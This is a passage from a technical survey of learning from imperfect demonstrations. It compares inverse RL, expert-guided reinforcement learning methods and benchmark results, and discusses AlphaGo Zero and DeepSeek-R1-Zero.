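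On the robomimic nut task, ILEED raised the success rate from 39% to 47% with demonstrations from the two weakest operators and from 66% to 73% with those from the two strongest. With demonstrations from all six operators, the success rate was 78% with or without ILEED, which is surprising because that set is the most mixed.

Expertise can also vary with the situation. In another experiment, each of three demonstrators was perfect at one stage of a three-stage task and acted correctly only 10% of the time in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.58, while ILEED scored 0.80 by learning which demonstrator was good at which stage. When all three were perfect at every stage, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

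The main limitation is the assumption that mistakes are random. If seven of ten drivers cut the same corner, the method will probably rate them as the skilled ones because they agree with each other. The method also faces an ambiguity that more data from the same situation cannot remove. If everyone goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, the ideal policy may be exactly that mixture, or it may be "always left" with an expertise of 0.4 for everyone. Beliaev and colleagues prove that connections between situations can resolve this ambiguity, provided that the skills each situation requires are already known.

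### Critiques in words

A weight sets how much an example counts but does not show what is wrong with it. Yang and colleagues attach a short written critique to every recorded step, describing how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. A program with rules for each task writes these critiques from measurements such as the distance to the object. A small language model then learns from both good and bad recordings to predict the critique from the situation and action. When the policy proposes an action in one of the expert's situations, the loss rises if the expert's critique is less likely given that action than given the expert's own. The language model is needed only during training.

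With a simple network as the policy, using critiques raised success from 34.4% to 47.2% on BlockPush and from 54.8% to 80.4% on Box-Close. It hardly helped on a task that requires inserting a peg precisely (66.4% to 67.2%). Changing the type of policy mattered more on BlockPush, where a plain diffusion policy reached 83.6% without critiques and 88.0% with them.

The accuracy of the critiques matters more than whether they are written in language. A version that replaced the written critiques with plain categories did about as well on Box-Close (82.0%), though worse on BlockPush (40.4%). When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques instead of the rule-based program, success on Box-Close was 55.2%, no better than with critiques shuffled at random. Its movement advice matched the program's only 19% of the time. Newer models may do better, but for now the method mostly suits tasks where an engineer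 can already write rules for good behaviour. Checking a few dozen critiques by hand before training would reveal the problem with little effort.

### Inferring the goal

All these methods still search for the best behaviour within the recordings. To do better than every demonstrator, a learner needs to know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Inverse RL tries to infer this, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe as learning why an expert acts rather than how. It usually searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. If the demonstrator is poor, such a reward favours the poor behaviour, and RL reproduces it.

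In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose three recordings show a van crossing an empty car park at 10, 15 and 20 miles per hour, and someone ranks the faster ones higher. An agent that cloned the recordings would drive at some mixture of these speeds. A reward that explains the ranking increases with speed, so an agent trained on it with RL would try 25 miles per hour.

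Their method, T-REX, works as follows:

1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best. The actions are not needed, only what happened.
2. Cut many pairs of short clips from demonstrations of different rank.
3. Train a network to give each state a reward, so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total. With totals of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the second clip is better is $e^{R_2}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$.
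4. Run RL on the learned reward.

The probability in step 3 is the softmax rule again, with a $\beta$ of 1 and a person choosing between clips instead of actions.

Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from partly trained RL agents in each of eight Atari games. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but did not give the scores to the reward network. Their method, T-REX, beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 to the demonstration's 32 in Breakout and 587 to 84 in Enduro. These T-REX scores are the best averages from three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

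A high score does not prove that the network found the right goal. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against 800 for the best demonstration, but the learned reward matched the true score poorly, and the agent had found a repeatable trick that appears in no demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning. An engineer can test for this by holding back some ranked recordings, preferably the best ones, and checking whether the learned reward ranks them correctly. This test cannot cover behaviour better than any recording, so if the van starts to skid at 23 miles per hour, ranking slower drives will not reveal it.

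T-REX can work even when the ranking contains mistakes. On Hopper, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Assuming that an agent's later attempts are better than its earlier ones also gave useful rewards. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best of those players in three of five games.

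### Exploring beyond the expert

Without rankings, a learner can still look for improvements by exploring. ILDE, a method from Zhao, Yu and colleagues' *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), combines three rewards. The first comes from a discriminator and is for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. The second is a curiosity reward, which is high wherever a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict what happens next. The third is a bonus for reaching states unlike those the learner has recently visited.

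In each of six Atari games, ILDE received a demonstration covering a tenth of one life, played by an RL agent. It beat that agent in all six games and averaged 5.33 times the agent's score. The ratio ranged from 1.1 in StarGunner to 11 in Qbert, and results varied widely between training runs.

Most of this gain came from exploration. Without the reward for resembling the expert, the average was still 4.71 times the expert's score, whereas an imitation method without exploration reached only 0.37 times. The demonstration also shapes the curiosity reward, so it still contributes, but the learner does well mostly because these games give points for reaching new situations. Gains over a curiosity-only method were smaller in robot simulations (998 against 997 on Walker2d, 1,878 against 1,447 on Hopper). Zhao and colleagues say that their method assumes a task that rewards novelty. Driving a van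 doesn't fit that assumption, because the easiest way to see something new is to leave the road.

### Goals and biases

A driver takes the coast road home every evening, although the motorway is ten minutes faster. The driver may enjoy the view, or may wrongly believe that the coast road is quicker. An automated van that learns from recordings of these trips should take the coast road in the first case and the motorway in the second, but the recordings are the same in both.

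Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They model behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward, where the planner is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, including all biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since the proof already assumes that the learner can predict everything the person will do.

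The natural reply is that the simplest explanation is probably right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants only to perform exactly these actions, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

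Some unrealistic explanations of a demonstrator's behaviour need only a description of that behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because each must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally and call it a conjecture. The result about opposite rewards is firmer. Reversing the reward in the true explanation, and reversing the planner so that it seeks low reward, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer.

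The two-option example contains the same ambiguity. Three choices of A favour A at 20 to 1 only if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ were −1, so that the expert tended to choose the option it believed was worse, the same choices would favour B at 20 to 1. The sign of $\beta$ cannot be inferred from the choices alone, so Hao and colleagues assume that it is not negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are the solution. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. It is not yet known which assumptions are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider three. The first is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some absurd explanations but not the reversed one, so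 they add one of the other two assumptions. These are that the person is close to optimal, or that the person's goal is known in some tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents that walked around a grid with good and bad squares. Some agents gave in to a small nearby reward on the way to a large one, some underestimated the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them, even when some of the rewards were known. The researchers conclude that a practical method will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

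Rankings also add information. They rule out both the explanation in which the person wants nothing and the reversed one, as long as the person ranking the recordings prefers the better ones. But the driver who wrongly believes the coast road is quicker may also rank it first, so a ranking can reflect the same mistake. Rewards that the learner measures itself, such as journey time, avoid this problem.

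The assumptions are harmless for many tasks. A robot operator who holds a nut over a rod clearly wants the nut on the rod. Ambiguity between goals and mistakes matters more when the learner must outperform the person or act in unfamiliar situations, because it has to decide which of the person's habits to drop. A team can test an inferred reward on cases where a goal and a mistake would lead to different choices, for example by showing the driver the real journey times and asking which road to take.

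## Combining an expert with the learner's own rewards

A reward lets the learner check the expert's choices and improve on them. For example, an automated van that measures its own journey times can discover that the motorway is faster, even if every driver it learned from took the coast road. The expert can spare the learner much of the trial and error that makes RL slow. The engineer has to decide what the expert contributes, in which situations, and for how long.

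Most of the methods use an actor-critic learner. The critic network estimates Q-values, and the actor is the policy, which training shifts towards actions with high estimated Q-values. An off-policy actor-critic learner keeps past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them, so it can also learn from steps that someone else took.

### Demonstrations as experience and as targets

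The simplest method is to put the demonstrations, with their rewards, into the replay memory. RLPD, a common baseline, draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own steps. The critic then has examples of success before the learner has succeeded. The method does not require the expert to be right, because a recorded mistake leads to a low reward.

A more direct method adds a cloning loss to the actor's usual objective. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) explains why cloning the expert only once, before RL begins, can waste part of the data. A robot hand learning to hammer in a nail must first learn to pick up the hammer. By the time it can pick up the hammer reliably, it may have forgotten what the demonstrations taught it about hitting the nail. The paper's method, DAPG, therefore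 keeps a demonstration term in the policy gradient during RL, with a weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule.

A fixed schedule takes no account of whether the expert is still better than the learner. The Q-filter does, because it applies the cloning loss only where the critic gives the demonstrated action $a$ a higher value than the actor's own action $\pi(s)$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) > Q(s,\pi(s))\}\,\right]$$

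When the van has drifted to the right, steering left has a Q-value of 980 and holding straight has 600, so the learner copies a driver who steers left. On an empty, straight road, the Q-values of two steering angles might differ by 0.3 while the critic's error is 20, so the filter switches on and off more or less at random.

### Imitating in proportion to confidence

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace the switch with a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, SPReD, trains several critics and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. One version, SPReD-P, sets the weight to the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

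$$w = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Q}_{\text{demo}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{learner}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{demo}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{learner}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 10 for the demonstration and 9 for the learner, and both standard deviations are 1, the weight is 76%. If the learner's average is 9.9 instead, the weight falls to 53%. The Q-filter would give the demonstration full weight in both cases.

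The other version, SPReD-E, weights each demonstration by $e^{A/\beta} - 1$, limited to between 0 and 1. Here $A$ is the demonstrated action's estimated advantage over the learner's own action, and $\beta$ grows with the spread of the estimates. A demonstration that looks worse than the learner's own action therefore gets no weight. When the critics disagree completely, SPReD-E hardly imitates at all, while SPReD-P still imitates at half strength.

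Zhu and colleagues tested both on eight simulated robot tasks that reward only success. They used 100 demonstrations per task (1,000 for stacking three blocks) and five training runs per method. The table shows success rates on five of the tasks after 1 million steps, or 10 million for stacking.

| Task | RL alone | Q-filter | Q-filter, several critics | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
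| Push an object | 30% | 79% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Pick and place | 8% | 61% | 69% | 64% | 89% |
| Stack two blocks | 1% | 5% | 14% | 6% | 92% |
| Stack three blocks | 0% | 5% | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| Rotate a block in the hand | 7% | 76% | 86% | 2% | 83% |

On stacking two blocks, SPReD-E succeeded 14 times as often as RLPD and about six times as often as the Q-filter that also has several critics. The second comparison is fairer because it isolates the effect of the smooth weight. However, the stacking demonstrations all succeeded, so an engineer who could run the expert directly would still have done better than with SPReD-E.

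Sometimes the recordings show only what happened, as a video does, and not which actions the expert took. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this case in a method called DIIQN:

1. For each recorded change of state, find the most similar change that the learner has produced itself, and assume that the expert took the same action.
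2. At each step, look up what the expert did in a similar state.
3. Train on a mixture of two Q-learning losses, one for the expert's step and one for the learner's. The expert's share grows with its lead in Q-value, with the amount of training in that region, and with the reliability of the inferred action.

Suppose the expert's lead gives a score of 0.73, confidence based on the training so far is 0.5, and the reliability of the action inference is 0.9. The method multiplies the first two to get about 0.37. The reliability only sets an upper limit, which 0.37 does not reach, so the expert's loss gets 37% of the weight. The recordings contain no rewards, so the expert's loss uses the reward that the learner received for its own action from a similar state. This makes no difference on the many steps where neither action would earn a reward, but it may credit the expert wrongly when only one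 of the two would have scored.

In four of five simplified Atari games, DIIQN scored 24% to 130% higher than the same Q-learning network without an expert. In the fifth, Freeway, RL alone already found a good policy and the expert added nothing. In Space Invaders, the expert averaged 95 points, while the learner reached 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. The expert's weight rose for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed level for a million, and then fell almost to zero by 5 million. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis recommend checking for this rise and fall. A weight that never rises suggests that the learner is not using the recordings, and one that never falls suggests that it has not outperformed the expert.

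An extension handles a learner that cannot perform any of the expert's actions, such as one that moves only diagonally while the expert moves only along the grid. It searches the learner's past experience for a short route that rejoins the expert's path. In a maze where the learner and expert shared only some actions, this version reached the best performance after 43,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for DIIQN and 121,000 for RL alone.

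### Letting the expert act

A queryable expert can also take control during training. JSRL (jump-start reinforcement learning) lets the expert play the first part of each episode and the learner the rest. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If the expert makes the first 15 choices, the learner succeeds about once in 32 attempts by choosing randomly. Once the learner has learned the last five choices, the expert stops one choice earlier, so the learner has only one new choice to learn.

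At every step, IBRL (imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning) compares the expert's action with the learner's and executes the one with the higher Q-value under the critic. It also uses the higher of the two values when it updates the critic, so the estimate for a state reflects the return available from the better action.

Residual RL always starts from the expert's action and trains the learner to add a correction:

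$$a = \text{clip}(a_{\text{expert}} + a_{\text{correction}},\, -1,\, 1)$$

If the expert steers at 0.3 and the correction can be at most 0.2 either way, the van steers between 0.1 and 0.5. This limit keeps a poorly trained learner from straying far from a good expert's steering, but if the expert is badly wrong, the correction is too small to turn the van left in time. Residual RL also needs the expert after training, which is a drawback if the expert is slow or expensive to run.

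Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, identify a weakness in IBRL's rule. In states where the critic rates the expert's action above the learner's, IBRL executes only the expert's action. The replay memory then gets no new evidence about the learner's action, so if the critic's estimate of that action is too low, it can stay too low indefinitely. The actor relies on this same estimate to improve.

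Their own method, EDGE, chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the values. It first computes a pessimistic value for each action from several critics:

$$\check{Q} = Q_{\min} - \kappa\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

With $\kappa = 1$, estimates of 10.4 and 10.8 for the expert's action give 10. Estimates of 9.5 and 11 for the learner's action give 8, mainly because the critics disagree about it. The expert then takes the step with probability

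$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\check{Q}_{\text{expert}} - \check{Q}_{\text{learner}})/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference matters. At $\tau = 2$, values of 10 and 8 give the expert control 73% of the time. If the learner's value later rises to 12, the expert's share falls to 27%. Both actions continue to produce evidence, so the critic can correct itself. The replay memory stores the executed action with the reward it actually earned. Unlike DAgger, EDGE can therefore train the learner to surpass its expert.

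The temperature needs tuning for each task, and the best values in the experiments ranged from 0.17 to 8.51. With the same difference of 2 points, the expert would act practically always at 0.17 and 56% of the time at 8.51. EDGE also roughly doubles the computation needed to choose an action, because the critics must evaluate two actions at every step.

### Why a method has to beat two baselines

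Berthelot and colleagues require a method to score higher than both the expert alone and RL alone. Two results from their benchmark show that either comparison can mislead on its own. On a glass furnace, the expert controller scored 4,315 points and every method that combined it with RL scored at least 5,405, but RL alone scored 5,406, so the expert had contributed almost nothing. On an aircraft task, residual RL scored 3,211 points and RL alone scored −6,099, but the expert alone scored 4,766, so on these figures it would have been better to run the controller without any training.

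For a fair test, the RL-only baseline should get the same number of steps and as much tuning as the combined method. The expert baseline needs enough rollouts to measure its average performance precisely, which is easy to neglect because the expert needs no training.

### A comparison on four tasks

Earlier papers had tested each method on different tasks with different experts. Berthelot and colleagues put five of them on the same base learner, SAC (soft actor-critic), and gave each 30 tuning trials per task. The four simulated tasks were:

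- Plane3DCircle, in which an aircraft follows a circle at a set altitude and a crash ends the episode. The expert is a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It copes badly here because the target direction keeps turning.
- FourTank, in which two pumps control the water levels in connected tanks. The expert is a well-tuned PID controller.
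- GlassFurnace, a slow heating process with several zones and a PID controller of middling quality.
- CheetahRun, in which a simulated animal runs as fast as it can. The expert repeats a fixed rhythm of leg movements without looking at the result.

Each method trained for 1 million steps, with 100 separate runs on the first three tasks and 50 on CheetahRun. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the runs, except the expert's, which are plain averages over 16 to 20 runs. "JSRL, gradual" moves the handover point earlier during training. "JSRL, warm start" gives the expert full control for the first part of training and the learner full control afterwards.

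| Method | Plane3DCircle | CheetahRun | GlassFurnace | FourTank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| RL alone (SAC) | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| JSRL, gradual | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual RL | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

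An expert helped most on Plane3DCircle, where RL alone never learned to fly well. There, four methods earned about twice as much reward as the expert, although the expert was poor. On CheetahRun, all five methods beat both baselines. On GlassFurnace, the largest gain over RL alone was 0.3%.

Berthelot and colleagues' tables show methods beating the expert on both FourTank and GlassFurnace, although they write that none did. On FourTank, only residual RL beat both baselines, while on GlassFurnace every method beat the expert by more than 1,000 points. They advise deploying the expert directly in such cases, which would give up a fifth of the available return on GlassFurnace. The advice is more reasonable for FourTank, where the expert's runs varied by about 18%. Its average of 246 could therefore easily be off by 10 points, which is more than the gap between it and any method in the table.

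### How the methods fail

The researchers describe three failure modes. The first is the critic's blind spot under IBRL, which they expect when the expert is nearly as good as RL can get. On FourTank, IBRL did earn slightly less reward than RL alone (p = 0.031 in a test of this one prediction). But both forms of JSRL earned even less, and neither picks actions by Q-value, so the blind spot is probably not the whole explanation.

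The evidence from Plane3DCircle is also mixed. After 300,000 steps, a version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher value scored 2,293. Choosing at random instead raised this to 6,109, penalising disagreement among the critics raised it to 5,468, and doing both raised it to 6,230. Either change alone gave most of the improvement. But after 1 million steps, IBRL scored slightly higher than EDGE, so the problem may mostly slow learning. An engineer can look for a blind spot by letting the learner act alone from states where the expert usually takes over, and comparing its actual return with the critic's estimate.

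The second failure mode is saturation in residual RL. When the expert is far from optimal, the necessary correction is larger than the limit allows. This explains why residual RL's return on Plane3DCircle was about a third of the other methods'. It doesn't explain why the return was also lower than the expert's, since a correction of zero would have matched the expert. That difference may be chance, because there were only 16 to 20 expert runs and their returns varied widely. Saturation is easy to detect because many corrections are exactly at the limit. The limit helps when the expert is good. On FourTank, residual RL performed as well as the expert from the start, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

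The third is a replay memory filled with poor data. In a warm start, all the early experience comes from the expert, so a badly adjusted expert fills the memory with poor examples and then gives no further help. To test this, Berthelot and colleagues altered the controllers' settings before training. On Plane3DCircle, the warm start had the best score with the normal expert, but fell to −6,590 with a badly adjusted one. EDGE fell to −4,745, which is significantly better but still a collapse. Repeating a short training run with a slightly altered expert would show whether a method is this fragile.

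After training, they also added noise to the observations and a constant error to the expert's actions. Residual RL was the only method that kept a positive return on Plane3DCircle under these disturbances, although it scored lowest of the five methods without them.

### The decision rule

Berthelot and colleagues use these results to derive a rule for choosing a method before training. The rule depends on whether failure ends the episode, what kind of disturbance to expect, and the expert's quality, which they define as the expert's return divided by the return of RL alone.

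| Situation | Recommended | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert quality of 90% or more, failure doesn't end the episode | Residual RL | IBRL |
| Expert quality of 60% or less, failure doesn't end the episode | IBRL or gradual JSRL | Residual RL |
| Failure ends the episode | Gradual JSRL or EDGE | Residual RL |
| The expert may be badly adjusted during training | Gradual JSRL or EDGE | Warm-start JSRL |
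| Noise or errors after training | Residual RL | |

The rule's suggested way to estimate expert quality is a short pilot run of RL alone, about a tenth as long as the full run. If a pilot run isn't possible, the default is to treat the expert as weak.

The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it summarises the same four tasks that produced it, and nobody has yet tested it on others. It doesn't cover an expert between 60% and 90%, such as the one on GlassFurnace. On Plane3DCircle, the two methods it recommends scored slightly lower than IBRL and the warm start, which it leaves out. The quality ratio is also unreliable when returns can be negative. For Plane3DCircle it comes to −78%, so the researchers' figure of 50% must be relative to the best combined method instead. Their 98% for FourTank also fits that comparison, while dividing by the score of RL alone gives 101%. A team can't know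 the best combined result in advance. Comparing the two baselines directly, in points, avoids the problem.

All the expert-guided methods in the benchmark also received the controller's internal state, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller, which would otherwise have been available only to the expert. Removing this input reduced EDGE's return on Plane3DCircle by about 70%.

### Combining the ingredients

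Many of these methods can work together. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) tested combinations of three strategies: using demonstrations directly in training, starting from a pretrained policy or critic, and mixing a cloned policy's actions with the learner's. The experiments used simulated robot arms that pushed, picked up and stacked cubes, and measured how quickly success rose compared with SAC alone.

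The best combination, and one of the simplest, put demonstrations in the replay memory and started from a cloned policy with an untrained critic. Pretraining the critic on the demonstrations often slowed learning, because the pretrained values were on the wrong scale and the learner had to correct them first. Among the methods that mix actions, residual RL learned fastest on its own, and IBRL worked best when demonstrations were also in the replay memory. CHEQ, which takes a weighted average of the expert's and the learner's actions, brought no improvement on its own, possibly because the average of two good actions can be a bad one, as with cloned steering angles.

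Two features of the experiment favour methods that use demonstrations directly. Each task had 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations from a trained RL agent, and the researchers kept only episodes with at least 90% of the agent's best return. Few projects have so much good data. The methods with demonstrations in the replay memory also made five training updates per step instead of one, and used five critics instead of two. Part of their advantage may come from this extra training.

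The ranking also changed on harder tasks, where demonstrations in the replay memory helped less, and an added cloning loss and some forms of critic pretraining helped more. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' weighted cloning loss far outperformed RLPD on stacking with only 100 demonstrations. For a hard task with few demonstrations, a weighted cloning loss is probably worth adding from the start.

### Learning how much control to give the expert

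Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's share of control as one more number to learn. Their October 2026 method works with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm:

1. Divide each episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps. At the start of each block, give the expert control with probability $\lambda$, which starts at 50%.
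2. Compare how much the expert's blocks and the learner's blocks improve the return.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the expert's lead is larger than a set price, and lower it otherwise.
4. Train the learner by policy gradient on its own blocks, and by cloning on the expert's.

Blocks are necessary because the effect of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow. If control switched at every step, the comparison in step 2 would be almost pure noise. Longer blocks make each comparison clearer but allow fewer comparisons. On the tasks measured, blocks of about 75 to 300 steps gave the best balance.

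The penalty is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the block results. If that deviation is 10 points, the expert has to lead by more than 3 points to gain control. Without a penalty, there would be no reason to change $\lambda$ once the learner had caught up with the expert. When the researchers removed the penalty, the expert still had some control at the end of training on 13 of 25 tasks. When they raised it tenfold, the expert lost control after 0.6 million steps on average, often before it had helped much.

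The experiments covered 25 continuous control tasks and 9 grid worlds, with experts that earned on average 60% and 73% of the best known return, respectively. On the control tasks, the method needed a median of 4.8 million steps to reach 75% of the best final return. JSRL needed 5.6 million, cloning followed by PPO 6.1 million, and PPO alone 10.1 million. The median speed-up over PPO on individual tasks was 2.55-fold. On the grid worlds, which give a reward only at the end, cloning followed by PPO was often faster, but it failed completely on two of the largest. The method averaged 96% of the best return there, and PPO alone 34%.

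The expert's share of control also depended on its quality. In one task, the expert planned its actions with a model of a cart and pole. With an exact model, the expert lost control to the learner after 9.8 million steps. When the model's masses were 90% too low, this happened after 2.2 million steps.

Even an expert that never succeeds can be useful. In a simulated crossing of a frozen lake, a third of the squares were holes and the ice sometimes deflected a move by 90 degrees. The expert took the shortest path, ignoring the slipping, and never got across. Neither did PPO alone. A learner trained with the new method kept to the expert's general route but stayed further from the holes, and it succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 28% for JSRL.

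The results are slightly less favourable on the two-baseline test than on average. The learner finished below its own expert on three of the 34 tasks, and on two of those, PPO alone beat both the learner and the expert. The method also uses a single number for the expert's share across the whole task, so it can't keep the expert just for a stage where it is still better, as EDGE or IBRL could. Its advantages are that it needs only the expert's actions and that the same penalty worked on every task.

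### Practice on real robots

A real robot can't practise for millions of steps, so people usually provide both demonstrations and corrections. HIL-SERL, a 2024 system by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, combines RL with corrections from a person who takes over control of the robot. It stores these corrections with the demonstrations in a memory that supplies half of each training batch. The reward comes from a classifier that detects task success from camera images. HG-DAgger would treat every correction as the right answer, whereas the critic in HIL-SERL can learn to give a clumsy correction a low value.

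Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a different method for a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Their method, RECAP, then repeats three steps for each new task:

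1. Run the robot, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let a person take over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a second network on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Use these predictions to label each action as good or not, and train the policy on everything, with the label as an extra input.

Suppose the second network predicts that folding a shirt will take 500 more steps. If it predicts 400 after the next 50 steps, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction, and those actions count as good. If it predicts 520, the robot is 70 steps behind, perhaps because it dropped a sleeve. Once trained, the policy receives the "good" label as input, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

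This method lets the policy learn from failed attempts without imitating them. Amin and colleagues chose it partly because the more common approach, weighting actions by their quality, effectively discards much of the data. Standard policy gradients are also hard to apply, since the probabilities of the movements the model generates are not readily available. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on RL for robot models, describes the training objective as a trade-off between ordinary cloning, without the label, and learning with the label.

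On some of the hardest tasks, practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These gains are relative to the model without its own practice. They show that practice improved the robot beyond what it learned from demonstrations, but not whether it outperformed the people who gave them.

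## Whether an expert start limits the learner

Starting from expert demonstrations gives the learner a policy to improve on, but it may also limit how good the learner becomes, because a policy that imitates the expert may never try anything the expert would not do. Game-playing programs allow the clearest comparisons, and the results for Go and StarCraft conflict.

### Go from human games and from random play

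DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs started as clones. A network learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved by RL, and a search program used it to look ahead during play. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and had only the rules. Its training repeats three steps:

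1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network.
2. The network trains to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of the game.
3. The improved network guides a stronger search in the next round of games.

The search replaces the expert. It usually finds better moves than the network does alone, and unlike a set of human recordings, it gets stronger as the learner improves.

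| Program | Start | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Random play | 5,185 |

A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Zero beat Lee 100–0 after three days of training, and a larger version beat Master 89–11 after 40 days.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger self-taught network after 40 days. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. Accuracy at predicting an expert's moves is therefore a poor measure of playing strength once a learner can find better moves than the expert's.

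That experiment compares RL with cloning alone, so it doesn't show that a human start harms RL. The match against Master is better evidence, because Master used the same algorithm and network design but began with human games. But Master also used handcrafted input features, which may have held it back. The 100–0 win over Lee is weaker evidence than the Master match, because two changes to the network design added about 1,200 rating points in a separate test, which is most of the gap between Zero and Lee. Master had also beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not keep it at a human level.

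### Reasoning without worked examples

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining, skipping SFT. The reward came from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although this stage of training included no examples of these.

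But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not penalise poor readability, so RL was unlikely to correct it. The company trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, by first fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples in a readable style, then alternating RL and further SFT. After the worked examples and the first round of RL, the model scored 74.0% on AIME, slightly below R1-Zero. The final version scored 79.8%. The worked examples thus made the answers readable without a lasting loss of accuracy, though the later training stages may have contributed more to the final score than the examples.

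Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on text that included a great deal of human mathematics, so it could already solve some of the problems before RL began.

### Rewards that chance never finds

In the JSRL example, the learner got a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row. With four options per choice instead of two, the probability of success by random choice is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-12}$$

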